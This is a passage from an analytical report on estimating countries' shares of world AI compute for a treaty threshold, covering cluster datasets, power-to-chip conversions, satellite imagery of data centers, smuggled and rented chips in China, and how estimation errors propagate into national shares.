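The list is missing American compute too. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and four of them (Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) design chips of their own. The list includes very few of those chips. Google's undisclosed compute alone could exceed all the compute hidden in China. Pilz and colleagues believe that the overall distribution is "broadly representative", and its agreement with import records gives that some support. But if they are right, it is partly because large omissions of American and Chinese compute roughly cancel out, which may not be true next year.

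A lower bound on non-participants' compute can still show that a treaty threshold has not been met. If their listed clusters held more than 20% of world compute, participants could not hold 80%, whatever the list had missed. But the 110,000 H100e listed for China in March 2025 were only about 1% of world compute, so this test would rarely be conclusive.

### A ranking that included unbuilt data centers

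Users of the dataset can make much larger errors. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by TRG Datacenters, added up 746 clusters from Epoch AI's dataset. It gave the United States 39.7 million H100e, the United Arab Emirates 23.1 million and China 400,000. Its total for the ten countries it ranked was 79 million. In January 2026, Epoch AI counted just over 15 million H100e sold worldwide, The Decoder reported.

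The ranking includes planned sites. The largest planned entries in the dataset, as it stood in mid-2025, account for nearly all of each total outside China:

| Country | TRG's total (H100e) | Largest planned sites in the dataset (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | 36.6 million |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 22.5 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 7.1 million |
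| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million |
| France | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |

South Korea's entire total is one proposed 3-gigawatt site. Half of the American total is a rumored Meta campus that Epoch AI rated "Unlikely" and described as a vague plan that would probably change. Most of the Emirati total is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi due in 2030. For sites that far off, Epoch AI makes a rough estimate from the planned power capacity and assumes that chips will keep becoming more efficient, so the totals include chips that have not been designed yet.

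TRG Datacenters also seems to have counted some of the plans twice. The Abu Dhabi campus includes a 1-gigawatt project called Stargate UAE, which has its own entry of 2.5 million H100e. Epoch AI links the two entries, but TRG's total for the United Arab Emirates is too large to have left either out.

Epoch AI had advised against using the raw file and recommended a processed one that leaves out rumors and possible duplicates. The processed file had 482 entries when Epoch AI documented its fields, so a ranking with 746 entries almost certainly used the raw file.

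A reader could have found the error without the dataset, because TRG Datacenters credited the Emirates with both 188,000 AI chips and 23.1 million H100e. That would make the average chip about 120 times as fast as an H100, while a Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast. The figures don't match because the entries for the largest planned campuses have a computing speed but no chip count.

Using these shares in a treaty would have absurd consequences. The Emirates would hold 29% of the ten countries' compute and could block an 80% threshold alone, while China, with 0.5%, would hardly matter. In the Federal Reserve's data for July 2025, all countries outside the United States, China and the European Union together had listed clusters worth about 200,000 H100s, so the Emirates could have had at most that much on the list.

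Planned sites are still useful to count, because a treaty may take years to gather members and drafters will want to know how shares could change. The Federal Reserve keeps them in a separate series that runs to 2030, when the American total reaches the equivalent of about 41 million H100s, close to the figure TRG Datacenters gave for 2025. The series leaves out China because too little is known about its plans, so even a correctly labelled forecast would understate China's share.

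### Counting buildings

Some comparisons count data centers instead of chips. Stanford HAI, using data from the directory Cloudscene, counts 5,427 data centers in the United States in 2025, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. Germany is ahead of China on that measure, but in TRG Datacenters' totals Germany has 51,000 H100e and China has about eight times as many.

The count gives a small site that hosts company websites the same weight as Colossus, which had four times the listed compute of the European Union. Stanford HAI cautions that the numbers do not account for the size, computing capacity or utilization of each facility. Counting only AI clusters does not solve the problem. TRG Datacenters found 230 in China and 187 in the United States, although the United States has far more compute. A participant could also raise its count by dividing one campus into several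 registered facilities.

### What official registers record

Governments could in principle replace press reports with compulsory reporting, and the European Union already collects data on individual sites. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year to a European database. The figures include installed power, energy and water use, floor area and reused waste heat. The minimum is low enough to cover any cluster that matters for a treaty, since 500 kilowatts can power only about 350 H100s and their servers.

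The EU's data center reporting scheme tracks energy efficiency and does not require operators to report how many AI chips they have or which chip models. In its data, a bank's servers can look much like an AI cluster with the same power demand. The EU also publishes totals by country rather than figures for each site, so outside researchers cannot use the database to fill the gaps in their lists. A treaty body would need access to the individual reports, and operators would also have to report their chips.

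American records are more scattered. The Environmental Protection Agency's facility registry holds site identifiers and each site's history of environmental compliance and enforcement, according to Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, the source list of a public data center tracker. Such records can confirm that a facility exists and sometimes who runs it, but not what computers are inside. The tracker takes its baseline from Epoch AI's databases, so finding a cluster in both does not independently confirm it.

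The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by speed, but owners enter it voluntarily, and its test uses 64-bit arithmetic, which suits scientific work. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku score about the same on that test, at 560 and 440 quadrillion operations per second. In the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI, Eagle is nearly seven times as fast, because Fugaku has no GPUs. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest clusters and the total extent of their infrastructure. Those reports would be closer than the Top500 to what a compute-share treaty would need.

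## Electricity use and satellite images

Press reports and official registers cover only the data centers that somebody has chosen to describe, but power use and heat are harder to hide. The largest clusters that Pilz and colleagues listed use as much power as a medium-sized city, and cooling equipment has to remove nearly all of it as heat. An outsider can estimate how many chips a site could run from its power use, and can estimate its power use from its cooling equipment.

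### From megawatts to chips

Less than half of the power in an AI data center goes to the AI chips, as Ostrovsky explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. The rest runs the other parts of the servers, the network and the cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its data center database, gives factors for removing these. For a site with 100 MW of total power and Nvidia H100s, the calculation goes as follows:

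1. Divide the total by the site's peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of its total power capacity to the capacity of its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others. This leaves 83 MW or 71 MW of "IT power" for the computing equipment.
2. Divide by 1.14 to remove computing equipment outside the AI servers. This leaves 73 MW or 63 MW.
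3. Divide by the server power per chip. An H100 has a rating of 700 watts, but Nvidia's eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. The site can therefore run about 57,000 or 49,000 H100s.

Dividing 100 MW by 700 watts would give 143,000 chips, between 2.5 and 2.9 times too many.

A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 MW for its servers, 145 MW of IT power, and 174 MW to 204 MW of total power. Press reports often don't specify which figure they mean. If the 100 MW in the example were IT power, the site could run 69,000 H100s. Mistaking total power for IT power inflates the chip count by 20% to 40%. National shares will also be wrong if companies in one country usually announce total power while those elsewhere announce IT power.

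For a world total, Epoch AI uses a shortcut, multiplying each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover the other power a data center uses. For an H100 this gives 1,750 watts, almost exactly the result of the longer calculation with a PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW) at full load, roughly the peak demand of New York State.

### Newer chips and empty racks

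Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so data centers using the same power can have very different amounts of compute. The table uses estimates from three pages of Epoch AI's database: *Huawei Horinger*, *Google Omaha* and *Colossus 2*. Colossus 2 is the Memphis data center of SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI.

| Site | Chips | IT power | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
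| Google Omaha, 2026 | TPUs from v5e to v7 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | not yet known | 395 MW | 904,000 | 2,290 |

By the calculation above, a site full of H100s would have about 690 H100e per MW. Google's Omaha site would have 4.5 times its present compute on 1.7 times its present power, so an estimator who kept using today's ratio of compute to power would miss most of the growth.

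Data centers can rank differently by power than by compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* placed Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic first, with 1,037 MW of IT power. That same month, Epoch AI called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data center, presumably because its Nvidia chips provide more compute per megawatt than New Carlisle's.

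Suppose treaty participants have 8 GW of IT power and use it as efficiently as Colossus 2 does, while non-participants have 2 GW and use it as efficiently as Horinger does. The participants then hold 80% of the power but 91% of the compute. If the efficiencies were swapped, they would hold only 62% of the compute.

Choosing the right ratio of compute to power requires knowing which chips a data center contains, which cannot be determined from its power alone. Where no one has disclosed the chips, Epoch AI infers them from its data on which chips the owner had bought one quarter earlier. The resulting compute estimate is only partly independent of the sales data, because only the power estimate is new evidence.

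Sites also take time to reach their planned capacity. Envision, a Chinese energy company, opened its Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia on 6 August 2026. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported the company's claim that the campus has a planned capacity of 2 GW and can support 1 million GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*, Envision had built 120 MW by the time analysts visited in September, and plans up to 800 MW by the end of 2027. If the 120 MW is IT power, it could run about 83,000 H100s. Counting the campus as a million H100s would add about 5 percentage points to China's share of a 20 million H100e world total, while the capacity actually built would add at most about 0.4 points.

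### Why national electricity figures don't give an AI share

Utilities record how much electricity a customer uses, but not what the customer's computers are doing. Researchers therefore estimate data center consumption from other data. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. The American Public Power Association gives 183 TWh for 2024 and 224 TWh for 2025.

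The two figures for 2024 are only 5% apart, but neither is much of a check on the number of chips. Smith and colleagues multiply shipments of servers and AI chips by the power each device uses. They lowered their earlier estimates for 2023 and 2024 largely because reported GPU shipments had fallen. If the shipment data omit some chips, the electricity estimate will omit their power too. According to Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) extended the laboratory's method to the whole world. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, instead starts from data center construction projects, so its estimates depend less on chip sales. But it must assume how many projects companies will finish and how heavily they will use them.

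Forecasts differ much more. For 2030, Smith and colleagues give a range of 521 to 843 TWh. *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the Electric Power Research Institute expects data centers to use 9% to 17% of American electricity by then, about 60% more than it had forecast two years earlier. Such forecasts would be a poor basis for predicting when participants will reach a threshold.

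Even an accurate figure for data center electricity use would include much ordinary computing, such as websites, email and company databases. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* gives IEA figures of 485 TWh worldwide in 2025, with 155 TWh at AI-focused data centers and 330 TWh at others. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that use grew 17% that year across all data centers and faster at AI-focused ones, so the AI-focused share is rising quickly.

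The American figure of 224 TWh is 46% of that world total, but Epoch AI's import data imply that about 67% of the world's AI compute was in the United States at the end of 2025. Electricity use understates the American share by about 20 points because ordinary computing is more evenly distributed across countries than AI computing.

An estimator could try to separate out AI's part of the American total. Applying the world average share (155 of 485) gives about 72 TWh, and assigning the United States 67% of the world's AI electricity gives 104 TWh. Both figures are consistent with Ostrovsky's statement that AI accounts for a few percent of American electricity use, but the second assumes the national share that the estimator was trying to find.

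The world total gives only an upper limit on China's data center electricity use. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* puts the world's data centers at about 415 TWh in 2024. Subtracting the laboratory's 192 TWh for the United States leaves 223 TWh for all other countries. If China used half of that, it would account for 27% of the world's data center electricity use, nearly three times its share of AI compute in the import data. The totals don't show how much of that difference comes from ordinary computing.

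How heavily chips are used also matters, because an idle chip counts towards a country's compute but draws little power. For 2030, Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers use 20% of their rated power when idle, that servers training models run at 80% of their capacity, and that servers running finished models average 20%. If power rises in a straight line with workload, training servers draw 84% of their rated power and servers running finished models draw 36%. The same electricity could therefore supply 2.3 times as many chips running models as training them.

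This could bias comparisons between countries. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reported an estimate by the Chinese technology company Tencent that GPUs in Chinese computing centers ran at less than 30% of capacity on average. By the same straight-line rule, a chip used at 30% draws 44% of its rated power. If other countries' chips ran at the 80% assumed for training, an estimate from electricity use alone would put China's compute at about half its true size.

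The IEA's figure of 155 TWh for AI-focused sites worldwide equals a constant 17.7 GW over a year. That would correspond to about 21 GW of installed capacity at 84% of rated power, or about 49 GW at 36%. Epoch AI's estimate, which reached 30 GW at the end of 2025 and was lower earlier in the year, fits within that range. But the top of the range is more than twice the bottom, so global electricity use is only a loose guide to the number of chips installed.

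### What satellite images can measure

Satellite images provide evidence about capacity that doesn't depend on how heavily the chips are used. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a typical data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Removing the heat this produces usually requires large cooling units around the building or on its roof.

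Epoch AI identifies AI data centers by their cooling units, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. It uses two kinds of images. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images that are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Commercial images, with pixels 30 centimetres wide or smaller, are sharp enough for an analyst to count the fans on each cooling unit.

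Epoch AI then uses a statistical model that it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. To get the site's IT power, Epoch AI multiplies this capacity by the number of units and divides by a cooling overhead, because the units also remove heat from lights and power supplies.

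One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 211.7 MW at the industry standard of 4,396 watts for every 3 gallons per minute.

Most results are less exact. Based on manufacturers' specifications, a unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions. In practice, Epoch AI has found smaller errors. Where it had another estimate for comparison, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that estimate. Epoch AI also calculates that its IT power estimate for any given site has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

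The 77% to 118% range may understate the model's errors at new sites, because the errors were larger before Epoch AI adjusted the model, partly to match the reference values. The factor of 1.4 is a safer guide. If the errors are lognormally distributed, the factor for a 90% interval is about 1.5, roughly the same as for Epoch AI's chip sales figures.

Errors that differ randomly between sites mostly cancel in a national total. With 25 sites of equal size, the factor of 1.5 would shrink to about 9% in either direction. Errors shared across sites would not cancel. For example, Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Repeating that mistake at every site with the same equipment would inflate the total for whichever country used that equipment most.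 The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Several kinds of evidence together give a better estimate than images alone. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of the total power per building, based on sources that included company reports, the cooling model and the number of chips. The estimates ranged from 139 MW to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites, one in Memphis and one in the United Arab Emirates, with the milestones their owners announced. Such comparisons are possible only where owners publish milestones, so they test the method in the countries where a treaty body would need it least.

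Large construction projects also give early warning that national shares may change. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub*, data centers take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total power. Smaller sites can be built much faster. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. A treaty body that checked a region twice a year could miss the entire construction of such a site.

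### Huawei's data center in Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It is a useful test case because it is a large Chinese site, of the kind that would matter most if China stayed outside a treaty. Epoch AI used seven high-resolution images, along with Huawei's statements and local government announcements, to date each building:

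| Date | Evidence | IT power | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans turning, cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 complete, fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (estimate) | Completion filing for Building 2, plus three months to install servers | 216 MW | 104,000 |
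| February 2028 (estimate) | Building 6 under construction | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The analysts can tell that a fan is turning because its blades leave coloured traces in the image. Cooling towers alone are not enough to show that a building is operating. In March 2026, Building 4 had cooling towers, but no water vapour was rising from them and a crane still stood over the building, so Epoch AI waited until May to count it. Counting it in March would have more than doubled the site's estimated compute two months too early.

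The cooling equipment could support more than 170 MW. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the four buildings with dense cooling have a combined capacity of 286 MW. Epoch AI multiplies such capacities by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding Horinger New Area development zone. This gives 217 MW for the four buildings, close to the 216 MW expected in December. Two other measurements support the 286 MW estimate. The substation could supply 304 MW, 6% more, and the backup generators 230 MW, 20% less.

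The occupancy figure is weaker evidence than the cooling estimate because it describes the whole zone rather than Huawei's buildings alone. The site would hold about 107,000 H100e if Huawei had filled every rack in its three operating buildings, and about 53,000 if it had filled half. Images of the roof can't show how many racks are filled, but an inspector could find out by walking through the buildings.

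Horinger has 81,000 H100e, about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, but it has 18% of the IT power. Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt, the same advantage that Xataka, citing SemiAnalysis, reports for Nvidia's newest chips. An estimator who measured the Chinese site's power correctly but assumed it used American chips would overstate its compute by a factor of about 2.5.

Official figures for the zone offer a rough check. Documents cited by ABC Color put its AI computing capacity at 146,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), but the article doesn't give the number format. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's campus alone is 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, which would exceed the zone's total if the official number were also in 8 bits. The two figures are compatible if the official one is in 16 bits, because most chips run half as fast in that format.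 The campus would then have about 80,000 of the 146,000 petaflops, and the zone's total would be about 148,000 H100e. An estimator would have to establish which format official Chinese figures use before relying on them.

An error in the Horinger estimate would hardly affect a treaty threshold. The site holds about 0.4% of a world total of 20 million H100e, so even an error of a factor of 1.4 would change China's share by less than 0.2 percentage points. Unmeasured sites could have a much larger effect.

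### Finding sites that nobody has listed

Finding an unknown data center is a different problem from measuring a known one. Epoch AI usually learns that a data center exists from news, company announcements or other databases, and then looks for it in satellite images. Its analysts do discover some sites in the images themselves. They found Amazon and Microsoft data centers in Ohio this way, but they were already studying one of Meta's in the same business park.

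Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 44% of world compute in September 2026 and 46% on 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79% for the later estimate. Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch AI sets a lower size threshold for sites in other countries to make the coverage more balanced. National shares calculated from this database would partly reflect where its researchers chose to look.

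*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines how detection changes with the size of a site, cites an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide (70% interval). The estimate is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese facilities. Many of these sites do no AI work, so a treaty body would have to examine each one. This would be a large task, but feasible with access to satellite images and some cooperation from governments.

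A data center of 10 MW holds roughly 10,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can still find most sites of that size if no one is deliberately concealing them. Detection is much less reliable for smaller sites, which use electricity much as many other commercial customers do and don't stand out in images. The number of places to check also grows rapidly at smaller sizes. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW. Even at larger sites, high and constant electricity use doesn't prove that a site runs AI, since it could be mining cryptocurrency. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10 GW, a third of what all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need.

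The 10 MW limit is approximate and comes from a single study that used public data. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that no one can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e with full confidence, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

Missing a small site matters much less for a share threshold than for a limit on training runs. With a world total of 20 million H100e, 20 undetected sites of 10,000 H100e each would add up to one percentage point. But one such site full of H100s could reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. A treaty body could therefore know the national shares well enough to start a pause and still be unable to enforce it.

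Chip sales limit how much compute unknown sites could hold. Starting from Epoch AI's ownership data, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace all but about a million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to an owner. If participants appeared to hold 80% of the 19 million traced H100e, and non-participants held the entire untraced million, the participants' true share would be 76%.

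## Combining the evidence into national shares

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from just over 5% to about 18%, although nearly all of them are based on data from one organisation, Epoch AI. Differences in units, dates and ways of assigning chips to countries explain more of the spread than errors do. For example, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counted Epoch AI's ownership data in gigawatts of electrical power instead of H100e, which raised China's share from about 5% to 11.5%.

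| China's share | Date | Unit | Chips counted as Chinese | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | End of 2025 | H100e | Owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled or rented chips | Epoch AI |
| 11.5% | Early 2026 | Gigawatts | The same | Europe 2031 |
| About 10% | Supplied from 2022 to mid-2026 | Computing power | Ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips | Epoch AI |
| About 18% | Supplied from 2022 to mid-2026 | Number of chips | The same | Banyan Hill |
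| 15% | May 2025 | 16-bit operations | In known clusters in China | Epoch AI |
| 14% | April 2026 | H100e | Available to Chinese users, including chips rented abroad | ChinaTalk |

(ChinaTalk calls its result "about an eighth" of the world's compute, but 2.8 million H100e out of 20 million is 14%.)

### What separates the published figures

The 18% and 10% figures differ only because they use different units, since both describe the same chips over the same period. The gap between 5% and 11.5% also comes entirely from units. For both 5% and 11.5% to be right, Chinese-owned chips must use between 2.2 and 2.5 times as much power per H100e as everyone else's, which is close to the difference in efficiency between Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2.

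Counting in H100e also lowers the 15% for known clusters to at most 11%, which removes four points of the gap between the cluster list and the import records. The remaining point or so could come from the list's poor coverage, errors in the import records, or the two sources' different dates.

Smuggled chips account for most of the difference between the ownership figure and the import figure, and including them would raise Epoch AI's 5% to about 9%. Rented chips add more if the estimator counts by use. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rented more than a third of their 2.8 million H100e abroad, or at least 930,000. In November, using a new model, it estimated the rented total at roughly 1.2 million. Sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, had added about 700,000 of that since January, which implies about 500,000 at the end of 2025. Renting therefore added between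 2 and 4 points to China's share at that date. That range reflects estimation error, because both estimates try to measure the same thing.

A country's share can change by several points depending on whether chips are assigned by ownership, use or location. For example, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the US Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. With a world total of about 30 million H100e in mid-2026, those chips would have added nearly 4 points to China's share by ownership and by use, and nothing to its share by location.

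A newer unit could change the figures again. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies an Epoch AI index that rates chips by how many requests they can serve at once when a model works through long tasks. The index depends on arithmetic speed, memory and the connections between chips. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's rated 8-bit compute in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity by this index. A country with 10% of the rated compute and no Blackwells would therefore have about 5% of the capacity, if its chips were typical of the world's non-Blackwell chips.

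China might do better than that, because it bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted them. Each H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably more powerful than an H100 for running finished models. Counting every H20 as one H100 would raise China's share at the end of 2025 from 9% to about 14%. The index is also uncertain. When Epoch AI tested it with the Kimi K3 model, the newest Blackwells reached about half their predicted speed.

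The published figures for the United States lie closer together:

| US share | Date | Unit | Chips counted as American | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | End of 2025 | H100e | Owned by five large American companies | Epoch AI |
| About 75% | End of 2025 | "Frontier" capacity | Held by the United States, rule not stated | 何 |
| 72% | Supplied from 2022 to mid-2026 | Computing power | Ended up in the United States | Epoch AI |
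| 78% | Supplied in the first half of 2026 | Computing power | Ended up in the United States | Banyan Hill |
| About 75% | May 2025 | 16-bit operations | In known clusters in the United States | Epoch AI |

The 71% and 72% figures agree partly by accident, because the first leaves out the smaller American owners and the second is an average over several years. At the end of 2025, American companies owned at least 77% of the world's AI compute, while data centers in the United States held about 67%. These shares differ by 10 points or more because one counts compute by owner and the other by location.

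The cluster figure contains more error. The import records imply that about 65% of the world's AI compute was in the United States in mid-2025, 10 points below the 75% on the cluster list. Counting in H100e would widen the gap slightly. Countries other than the United States and China have about 10% on the list, but 18% in the import records since 2022 and more than that in 2025. The most likely explanation is that the list misses many clusters in those countries, though the import records may also include servers that later left them.

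### A band for China at the end of 2025

Estimating China's share at the end of 2025 requires figures for the chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made at home, the chips smuggled in, and the world total. Adding legal purchases to smuggled chips combines a count by owner with a count by location, but this adds little error here because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most of the chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China.

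The legal and domestic chips come to about 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI implies this figure when it describes nearly 300,000 H100e of allegedly diverted chips as roughly a quarter of China's legal and domestic supply. Adding up the parts gives the same result. ChinaTalk counts about 460,000 H100e of legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD since 2020, Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's Ascends in 2024 and 2025 add 710,000, and Cambricon adds 29,000. (ChinaTalk took its purchase figures largely from Epoch AI, so the match shows that the numbers are consistent, not that they are right.)

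For the world total, adding 5% to Epoch AI's 20 million H100e, to allow for the designers it leaves out, gives 21 million.

| Millions of H100e | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal or domestic | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Smuggled | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.60 |
| China's total | 1.49 | 1.86 | 2.80 |
| Share of 21 million | 7.1% | 8.9% | 13.3% |

The 21 million already includes the smuggled chips, and adding them again would lower the high estimate from 13.3% to 12.4%.

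So far the table treats the legal and domestic chips as certain, and the Ascend count is not. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 530,000 H100e, and a defensible range is 350,000 to 620,000. China's total could therefore be 180,000 lower or 90,000 higher. Since errors about Huawei have little to do with errors about smuggling, both are unlikely to reach their extremes together. The usual way to combine independent errors is to square each distance from the middle, add the squares and take the square root:

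- Low end: √(0.37² + 0.18²) = 0.41, so China's total is 1.45 million H100e, or 6.9%.
- High end: √(0.94² + 0.09²) = 0.94, so the total is 2.80 million, or 13.3%.

Uncertainty about Huawei's chip count widens the range for China's share by only 0.2 percentage points. But if the US Commerce Department's count of 200,000 Ascend chips were right, China's total and the world's would each fall by about 420,000 H100e, and the middle estimate of China's share would fall from 8.9% to 7.0%.

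An error in the world total has a similar effect. If the true total were 10% larger or smaller and China's count stayed the same, the middle estimate would be 8.1% or 9.8%.

Taken at face value, the published numbers put China's share between 7% and 13%. Most of that uncertainty comes from smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's interval for them is probably too narrow because its two methods share evidence. Using a wider interval, between 200,000 and 1.9 million, and including the uncertainty about Huawei gives a range of about 6.5% to 15%. In both cases the middle is about 9%, and the upper end is much further from it than the lower end.

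The import records, which put China's share at about 10%, offer a rough check. A 10% share of 21 million H100e would be 2.1 million, of which about 900,000 would have to be smuggled. That figure is above Epoch AI's median but well inside its interval. Excluding the third that is rented, ChinaTalk's April estimate is less than 1.9 million H100e, or under 9%. Neither check can rule out a share of 7% or 13%.

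### How an error passes into a share

The size of an error in the share S follows from the ratio of participants' compute, A, to everyone else's, B. Since A / B = S / (1 − S), taking logarithms gives

ln(S / (1 − S)) = ln A − ln B

Differentiating both sides gives dS / (S(1 − S)) = d ln A − d ln B. A small change in ln A is simply the percentage error in A, so for small errors

ΔS ≈ S(1 − S) × Δ ln(A / B)

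The factor S(1 − S) is largest when the share is 50% and shrinks towards either end. This table shows how far the share moves when the ratio A / B is wrong by 10%:

| True share | S(1 − S) | Error in the share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 points |
| 70% | 0.21 | 2.1 points |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 points |

When non-participants hold only a small share of compute, an error in estimating their compute has little effect on the participants' share. If participants are thought to hold 95% and the others turn out to have twice as much compute as estimated, the participants' share falls to 90.5%. The same error would lower an estimated share of 50% to 33%.

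The same percentage error in a country's compute shifts the American share by more points than China's. A 10% error in a country's compute relative to the rest of the world's moves China's 9% share by 0.8 points and the United States' 67% share by 2.2 points. China's compute is harder to measure to within a given percentage, but the American share could easily be wrong by as many points.

The approximation gets worse as errors grow. When the true share is 80% and B is too low by a factor of 1.5, the formula gives an error of 6.5 points. Multiplying the true odds of 4 to 1 by 1.5 gives 6 to 1, or a share of 85.7%, so the exact error is 5.7 points. For errors as large as those in the smuggling estimates, working with the odds and converting back to a share at the end is better.

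### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

An interval for the share also depends on how the errors in A and B are related. If σ(A) and σ(B) are the spreads of ln A and ln B, and ρ is the correlation between them (1 if they always move together, 0 if they are unrelated, −1 if they always move in opposite directions), the spread of ln(A / B) is

√(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρ σ(A) σ(B))

Suppose that the estimated share is 80% and that each group's compute has a 90% interval of a factor of 1.5 either way.

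| Correlation | 90% interval for the share |
|---|---|
| −1 | 64% to 90% |
| 0 | 69% to 88% |
| 0.8 | 76% to 84% |
| 1 | exactly 80% |

Errors in estimates of Nvidia's sales tend towards the bottom of this table, because Epoch AI divides a single Nvidia total among the owners. If that total is too high, so is every owner's estimate. Epoch AI warns that this makes the owners' intervals overlap more than they should.

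A mistake about prices shows how much cancels. Nvidia chips make up roughly 13 million of the 21 million H100e, after subtracting the other designers' chips. Suppose that Epoch AI's prices are too high, so that Nvidia really sold 10% more chips, and the world has 1.3 million H100e more than anyone thought. China's share, which was 8.9%, then depends on whether the same mistake affected the Chinese figures:

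| Chinese figures that also rise by 10% | China's share |
|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia purchases and smuggled chips | 8.8% |
| Legal Nvidia purchases only | 8.5% |
| Neither | 8.4% |

Even in the worst case, an error of 1.3 million H100e shifts China's share by half a percentage point. Some errors may not fully cancel, because the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China have separate prices from its main products, and the smuggling estimate uses seller counts as well as dollar values. Errors about Huawei do not cancel at all, because they have no counterpart outside China.

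By contrast, when an estimator counts chips in Malaysia that have been smuggled into China, A is too high and B is too low by the same number, so the total is still right. The error in the share is the number of misplaced chips divided by the world total, regardless of how large the share is. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e therefore shifts the share by 3.1 percentage points, about six times the worst-case price error, although it involves half as many chips.

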